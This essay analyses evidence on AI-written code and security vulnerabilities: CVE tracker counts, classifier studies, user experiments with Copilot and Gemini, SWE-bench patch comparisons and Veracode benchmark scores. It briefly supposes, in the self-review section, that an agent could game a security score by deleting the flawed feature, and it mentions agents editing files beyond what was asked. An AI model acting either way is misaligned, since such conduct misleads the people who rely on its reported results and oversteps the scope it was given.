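The radar recorded 74 confirmed cases between 1 May 2025 and 20 March 2026. The monthly figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, and the total for 2025 from Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*.

| Period | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
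| March 2026 | 35 |

The March figure covers only about the first 20 days. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* breaks down those 35 cases by tool: 27 for Claude Code, 4 for GitHub Copilot, 2 for Devin, and 1 each for Aether and Cursor. Four days later, the radar's dashboard listed 78 cases from 46,831 advisories, with 43 of the cases rated high or critical. The dashboard labels all of them CVEs, although some have only a GitHub advisory number.

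About 20 of the 74 cases come from one project, OpenClaw, as do five of the ten newest entries on the dashboard. The total could therefore change noticeably depending on how one team decides to use its agent, or whether a few researchers decide to examine that team's code.

### Why 35 cases in a month is not a rate

The radar's count rose from 6 cases in January to 35 in March, but the radar doesn't publish the number of commits, so nobody can tell from its counts whether agents' code became more or less secure. For example, if agents made 10,000 commits in the affected projects by January and 60,000 by March, the rate would have barely changed, from 0.60 cases per 1,000 commits to 0.58.

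Agents' output grew. In the most widely used packages, commits with Claude Code's trailer increased 21-fold between December and March. The number of advisories also grew. According to *Agents on the Patch Path*, GitHub reviewed at most 422 of the advisories published in any month of 2025, but at least 1,366 of those published in each month from March to July 2026. More advisories give the radar more chances to find a case, even if agents write the same code as before.

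Counts from later months will be even harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, and AI companies then began using such models to search important software. A jump in CVEs after that date is therefore partly due to this searching.

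Dividing a case count by the wrong measure of exposure can produce a rate that is more misleading than the count itself. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, told The Register that Claude Code alone had made more than 15 million public commits. Dividing all 74 cases by 15 million gives 5 per million commits, about 750 times lower than the human rate in Perl and colleagues' data. But most of those commits are probably in small projects that no security researcher has examined, and nearly all are recent, whereas Perl and colleagues studied 66 established projects whose flaws people had had years to find.

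The radar also doesn't count the vulnerabilities that people introduced. Zhao explicitly rejects subtracting the 78 AI cases from the 46,831 advisories and attributing the other 46,753 to people, because a case without a signature could still involve AI. Only 24% of the advisories had a known fix, and the radar could not look for the code's author without one.

Zhao also argues that if AI had introduced only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities while Claude Code made over 4% of public commits, AI code would be far safer than human code, which he does not find credible. He concludes that the low number "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality." The blind spots are real, but the count could be low even without them because of the age of the code.

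Suppose agents wrote 4% of all commits over the past year and none before that, and introduced vulnerabilities as often as people. If vulnerabilities take a median of four years to find, only about 16% of those found this year are in code less than a year old. Agents would have introduced 4% of that 16%, or 0.6% of the total. The radar's 78 cases are 0.7% of the advisories with a known fix. The match is a coincidence, since the 4% was a recent peak and the radar misses some cases. Still, even if a tracker could detect all of the agents' work, a share below 1% would be compatible with agents being no safer than people.

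To turn the list into a comparison, the laboratory would need to count the commits with and without an AI signature in the roughly 10,000 repositories that a full run downloads, and investigate both groups equally thoroughly. Currently, only the signed commits go through the final check. In Hinrichs and colleagues' sample of Java vulnerabilities, just 16% of the commits that the basic SZZ algorithm returned were correct. Comparing checked agent cases with unchecked human ones could therefore inflate the human count about sixfold.

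### How many cases the radar misses

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times what the radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The estimate is based mainly on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories at the time and appeared to be largely vibe-coded. The project's developers had removed most traces of AI tools, so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI had introduced all of OpenClaw's flaws, the radar would have missed about 14 out of 15 there.

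OpenClaw is probably not typical. Zhao chose it as an example because its developers relied so heavily on AI and had removed the signatures. In a project where people write most of the code and agents sign their commits, the undercount could be much smaller. A better estimate would require randomly sampling vulnerabilities from many projects and asking the developers whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code.

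Zhao's multiplier also corrects only for missing signatures. If AI introduced the same share of the advisories that have no known fix, tracing those as well would raise the count from 78 to about 325, and applying the multiplier would then give between 1,600 and 3,300 cases. Including flaws that never receive an advisory would raise the estimate further, and errors by the language model could make it too high or too low.

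Missing signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no trace, so Claude Code's share of the March cases (27 of 35) may reflect its popularity and its signature more than the quality of its code.

The laboratory plans to recognise AI-written code by its style, including its variable names and error handling. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested detectors on commits without signatures. It concludes that a detector's score can help to decide which commits to examine first, but that only disclosure identifies the commits an agent wrote. A radar that relied on style would find more cases, but it would also attribute to agents some vulnerabilities that people introduced.

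### When AI wrote the fix

An AI signature on a commit linked to a CVE doesn't necessarily mean AI caused the vulnerability. In the web shop, the radar would check who wrote commit B, which introduced the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* would look at commit C, the repair, because that is the commit advisories usually cite.

Of 35,774 reviewed advisories, 469 cited a commit with evidence of an agent. In 448 of these, the commit credited an AI tool, and in the other 21, the commit only added instructions or settings for an AI tool. Such advisories made up 1.0% of the total in 2025 and between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September 2026. This increase mostly shows agents helping to fix vulnerabilities, but someone who searched CVE records for commits signed by AI could mistake it for a rise in AI-written vulnerabilities.

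Claude is the most common tool here too, credited in 306 of the 448 advisories (68%). Its share of the radar's March cases was 77%. Claude leads the lists of both repairs and flaws, as one would expect of a popular tool that adds its name to its work.

The repaired vulnerabilities differ somewhat from others published in the same months. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses, appeared in 11.1% of the advisories with agent evidence and 5.4% of the others. Missing authentication was also about twice as common, and cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, was half as common. The paper doesn't attribute these differences to mistakes typical of agents. They could reflect the kinds of projects that adopted agents early, and people may have written the original flaws.

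### Wang and colleagues' 7,000 CVE-linked changes

Wang and colleagues used a classifier to label both the vulnerable and the patched code in more than 7,000 changes linked to CVEs. Their paper therefore reports separately the share of flaws and the share of fixes that the classifier labelled as AI-written.

The classifier labelled less than 25% of the flaws as AI-written. Its false-positive rate is about 29%, so people could have written every flaw. The results for early 2022 also suggest false positives, because the classifier attributed about 25% of the flaws to AI when the first widely used AI coding assistant was less than a year old and much of the vulnerable code must have been written before its release.

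The paper's results also contradict each other on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes. In the comparison by language, AI's share of flaws is higher than its share of fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust, 2.5 in C, 4.9 in PHP and 7.6 in C#. The comparison over time shows the reverse, with AI's share of fixes 3 to 5 points higher than its share of flaws throughout 2022 and still higher for most of the following years.

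Small differences like these are hard to interpret because the vulnerable and patched versions are nearly the same text. If a person adds a two-line check to a long function that AI wrote, even a perfect classifier would label the patched function as AI-written, and the paper would count the fix as AI's. The method also classifies the code by its style just before the fix, including any edits made after the flaw appeared, instead of tracing the flaw to the commit that introduced it.

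The same problem affects the findings about particular weaknesses. The classifier labelled 50.7% of the flaws in CWE-1236 (dangerous formulas in exported spreadsheets) and 43.1% of those in CWE-916 (weak protection of stored passwords) as AI-written. Both weaknesses are common in web and business software, which is often written in languages such as C#, and the classifier labelled 45% of all C# files as AI-written. A weakness found mostly in such languages would have a high AI share regardless of who wrote the code. That could also explain why 86.8% of the AI-labelled flaws were open to attack over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-labelled ones. The two groups hardly differed in severity, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10.

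Even if the labels were accurate, they wouldn't give a usable ratio, because the result depends on which estimate of AI's share of code is used. If AI wrote a third of all code, which is in the middle of the paper's estimates by language, and introduced 25% of the vulnerabilities, its rate would be about 0.67 times the human rate. If it wrote 60% of the code, the paper's estimate for 2022, the ratio would be 0.22.

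## What same-task experiments show

Experiments that give people and AI the same task avoid most of the problems with repository data. Neither side gets easier work, and the researcher knows who wrote the code, doesn't have to trace flaws through a project's history, and can inspect every solution immediately instead of waiting years for somebody to find a flaw.

These experiments are less realistic, though. A typical task takes a few hours, starts from a single function or an empty project, and involves no reviewers or real users.

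The choice of tasks can determine which group looks safer. Suppose people leave a flaw in 20% of tasks of either kind, while an agent leaves one in 10% of database tasks and 40% of permissions tasks. With equal numbers of each, the agent leaves a flaw in 25% of tasks, which is 1.25 times the human rate. If three-quarters are database tasks, the agent leaves a flaw in 17.5%, which is 0.88 times the human rate.

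### Early experiments with autocomplete

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 known vulnerabilities that developers had introduced in C and C++ projects, deleted the vulnerable lines and everything below them, and had GitHub Copilot continue from there. Copilot wrote the same flaw in 51 cases (33%), the developers' eventual fix in 39 (25%) and something else in 63 (41%).

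Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their design doesn't support that conclusion. They tested only places where a person had written vulnerable code, which set the human failure rate at 100%. A second programmer starting from the same point would also have avoided some of the flaws. A fair test would include places where the developer wrote safe code, since Copilot might have introduced a flaw there. They also didn't check the 63 other answers for new vulnerabilities.

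Copilot wrote the eventual fix more often for newer vulnerabilities, producing it for 16% of those published in 2017 and 41% of those published in 2019. Asare and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fixes may have been in its training data.

Two early user studies compared people with and without an assistant, and they reached different conclusions. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 105 students to work with or without an assistant based on an early OpenAI model, and 58 of them completed code for analysis. They had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with the assistant made critical security errors at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it.

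In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. If the students also wrote about 63% of the code, both sources had about the same number of bugs per line.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. According to the summary by Jost and colleagues, the 47 participants were students and professionals who did security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C with another early OpenAI model. Sandoval and colleagues gave students ordinary programming tasks instead, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Both samples were also small. In a later study with 25 participants, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot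 led to more secure solutions on the harder problems, but they found no effect on the easier ones.

These studies tested autocomplete, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Today's agents can look up how a project's existing handlers check permissions, which autocomplete often had no access to, but they can also change files they weren't asked to change.

### Developers with and without Gemini

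Jost and colleagues ran a more recent experiment with Gemini as a chat assistant. They recruited developers through the freelance platform Upwork to build a small Python website where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. They instructed all participants to pay attention to security. Two researchers then checked each working program for five flaws and ran two scanners to catch anything they had missed.

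| Programs with the flaw | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average number of the five flaws | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

(In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the visitor didn't intend.)

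Jost and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but that doesn't mean the groups were equal. Dividing the paid Gemini group's average number of flaws by that of the group without AI gives 0.86, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.00. The data therefore fit anything from no effect to about a quarter fewer flaws. They are hard to reconcile with paid Gemini making this kind of program much less secure.

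The clearest gain was in password storage, where the solution is to call a standard function. Gemini made almost no difference in preventing request forgery, which requires the programmer to add a protection the task didn't mention. Developers with no security experience seemed to benefit most. They avoided an average of 2.7 of the five flaws with paid Gemini, compared with 1.8 without AI. Developers with security experience avoided 2.0 with paid Gemini and 1.8 without AI. These subgroups contain only 19 to 31 people, so the pattern could be due to chance.

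The experiment tested people working with Gemini's assistance, so its results can't be carried over to an agent that writes the whole program unattended. Participants estimated that they had adopted a little over half of Gemini's suggestions, and some described checking them against what they already knew.

### Patches for the same GitHub issues

*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared developer and AI patches for the same problems. The problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of issues from popular Python projects on GitHub, each with the pull request that resolved it.

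Sajadi and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.3 by itself on all 21,294 issues. They gave Llama each issue and the files that the developer had changed, and it returned complete new versions of those files. For the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set, they also examined published patches from three agent frameworks: OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and Honeycomb. An agent framework is software that lets a model search a project, edit files and, in some cases, run commands.

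Three scanners checked the changed files before and after each patch. A new vulnerability counted only if at least two scanners reported it in the same file, a rule meant to reduce false alarms. The last column of the table gives the number of files with at least one such vulnerability.

| Author of the patches | Issues | Semgrep | CodeQL | Bandit | Files where two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
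| Developers | 21,294 | 9 | 41 | 1,348 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 323 | 62 | 1,055 | 185 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 447 | 64 | 1,383 | 195 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Honeycomb | 2,294 | 19 | 3 | 37 | 2 |

The paper's headline finding is that Llama introduced nearly nine times as many vulnerabilities as developers. That ratio compares Llama's 185 vulnerable files with the developers' 20 vulnerabilities, which were in 17 files. Counting files for both gives a ratio of about 11.

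The ratio depends heavily on the scanner. Semgrep flags 36 times as many problems in Llama's code as in the developers' code, CodeQL 1.5 times as many, and Bandit 0.8 times as many. Requiring two scanners to agree removes most of Bandit's warnings, but it also removes any real flaw that only one tool can detect. The result therefore mostly concerns flaws for which several scanners have rules, such as running text as a system command, and provides little evidence about others, such as missing permission checks.

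Llama's most common flaws were command injection (97 cases) and eval injection (54), in which a program runs text as code. In the quantum computing project Qiskit, for example, Llama's code passed user input to Python's `eval()` function, while the developers' code strictly sanitised it. In another case, Llama was asked to improve password hashing and wrote a new hasher based on SHA-256, whose speed makes passwords easier to guess. The project already had a stronger method that Llama could have upgraded.

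### What the agents' counts mean

The study doesn't count developers' vulnerabilities for just the 2,294 issues that the agents attempted. If the developers' 17 files were spread evenly over all the issues, about two would be from those 2,294. AutoCodeRover's three files and Honeycomb's two are therefore no evidence that those frameworks did worse than developers, but the numbers are too small to show that they did equally well.

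OpenHands is different, but its total of 195 findings is misleading. Twelve were in tests and 35 were in scripts for reproducing a bug, which would not normally run in the finished program. The other 148 came from only 15 issues, and three of those accounted for 124 findings. For one issue in the web framework Django, OpenHands produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines.

Counting issues instead of files limits the influence of such runaway patches. OpenHands introduced a vulnerability in 15 of 2,294 issues (about 0.7%), still several times the number expected for developers.

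Sajadi and colleagues attribute OpenHands' high count partly to its autonomy, because it can run commands, create files and make sweeping changes. Their data on AutoCodeRover support this. It used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but introduced vulnerabilities in only three issues, compared with 15 for OpenHands. That gap is unlikely to be chance, so something about the framework probably mattered, though the two frameworks differ in more than autonomy.

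Some findings would not be exploitable. In one Django patch, OpenHands replaced the project's usual database functions with a hand-built SQL query and inserted column names directly into it. Two scanners flagged this as SQL injection. But the names come from rules that a site's own programmers normally write, so an attack would work only on a site that built those rules from a visitor's input. The patch still removed a protection, which is a reason to reject it even if no attacker could use the flaw.

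### Developers' accepted patches are a selected comparison

The developers' patches in SWE-bench are the versions that projects merged after any review and testing, but the AI patches were not screened this way. The three frameworks resolved only 29%, 25% and 22% of the issues, so maintainers would have rejected most of their patches for not working, regardless of whether they were secure.

This selection favours the developers, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap with Llama. If developers' first drafts had contained as many vulnerable files as Llama's patches, review and testing would have had to remove about 91% of them to leave 17 instead of 185. *The Quiet Contributions* found that detectable vulnerabilities did not influence whether agents' undiscussed pull requests were accepted, which suggests that review and testing remove a smaller share.

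Unlike a developer, Llama also couldn't search the rest of the project or run the tests, and it had to return whole files, so it could alter code unrelated to the issue. But Sajadi and colleagues told it which files to change, which a developer has to work out.

A fairer version of the study would keep only AI patches that pass the project's tests and compare them with the first version of each developer's pull request. It would also use newer agents, because OpenHands and AutoCodeRover used a version of Claude from October 2024, and agents have improved so much since then that these counts are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

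### Conditions linked to vulnerable patches

Llama's vulnerable patches changed an average of 1.7 files and contained 107 generated lines of Python, compared with 1.3 files and 82 lines for all its patches. This resembles the effect of size on human commits. The project's size, complexity and number of contributors were not significantly related to the number of vulnerabilities.

Issues with no code in their description were also riskier, making up 41% of all issues but 52% of those where Llama introduced a vulnerability. This implies that Llama was about 1.5 times as likely to introduce a vulnerability when the issue contained no code, a difference that could matter to someone writing instructions for an agent. Sajadi and colleagues call the effect negligible because the correlation is only 0.019, but correlations with rare events are almost always tiny.

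The paper also links vulnerabilities to incomplete bug reports, but the evidence is weaker. Among the bug reports for which Llama wrote vulnerable patches, 49% described the expected behaviour and 66% gave steps to reproduce the problem. The paper does not give these figures for bug reports that led to safe patches. If those reports were equally incomplete, missing information would not be a risk factor.

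### Why a benchmark pass rate is not a comparison

Security benchmarks test many models on the same tasks and report the share each completes without a flaw. The best-known results come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of weakness. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The function can be written safely or unsafely, the instructions don't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the answer.

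Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 55% in that update and 56% in July. In October the average rose to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Their score was one point, or about one task in 80, above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. Veracode (2026) nevertheless presents it as a record that breaks "the previous high of 68%".

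The rise in the average is also hard to interpret because Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, and adding newer models could account for some of the gain (Vonk, 2026, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*). The results for each type of weakness hardly changed.

| Weakness | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
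| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk also noticed that the four October figures average 50.4%, not the headline 62%. The two averages should match if each weakness had the same number of tasks, as in the spring description. The July release has a similar problem, since coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, both below the overall 56%. The breakdowns may be lower because they include older models that the headline figure leaves out, but Vonk found no explanation in the October announcement.

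The average, whatever its correct value, depends on which weaknesses Veracode chose to test. Log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records, counts as much as SQL injection. Removing it would raise the October average from 50% to 63% without any change in the models. Testing only cryptography and SQL injection would give an average of 86%.

A failure rate of 38% also can't show whether AI does worse than people, because no people attempted these tasks, and human programmers can fail often too. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, the developers without AI left SQL injection in 21% of their programs and cross-site scripting in 79%. The models in Veracode's October test failed 16% of the SQL injection tasks and 82% of the cross-site scripting tasks. These results can't be compared directly, because Jost and colleagues checked whole websites by hand and Veracode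 scanned single functions, but they do show that a high failure rate on tasks like these is not unique to AI.

Veracode tested models without the abilities that agents have, such as running a scanner and fixing the problems it finds. DryRun tested three coding agents, but it also chose the tasks and had no people attempt them. Benchmarks such as SecRepoBench are more realistic because their tasks are set inside real repositories. Comparing their pass rates with human performance would still require people to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

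### Security instructions and self-review

The instructions given to an assistant affect every comparison of this kind. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed professional engineers in coding sessions and found that assistants produced working but "security-incomplete code" unless the engineer asked for more. The engineers' attention to security also moved from writing code to reviewing it. How long they had worked with AI tools didn't reliably predict how secure their results were.

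In their reruns, Deng and colleagues directly measured the effect of a request's wording. Flaws returned in 11.0% of runs when the request asked for production-ready code and in 45.7% when the request was detailed and technical. Like Asare and colleagues, they started from known failures, so these percentages are not general failure rates.

The evidence on self-review is more indirect. In Veracode's July results, models that reason before answering passed 56% of the tasks, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review, but the two groups of models also differ in age and training. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to run one agent on the same tasks with and without a separate review step, then check that the reviewed code still works, because an agent could improve its security score by removing the feature that contained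 the flaw.

The wording of the request alone could reverse a comparison between the agent and human developers. If developers were to introduce the flaw in 15% of attempts at the features that Deng and colleagues used, the agent would be 3.0 times as likely as a developer to introduce it after a detailed request, but 0.7 times as likely when asked for production-ready code. Giving developers the same requests would show whether the wording changes their results too.
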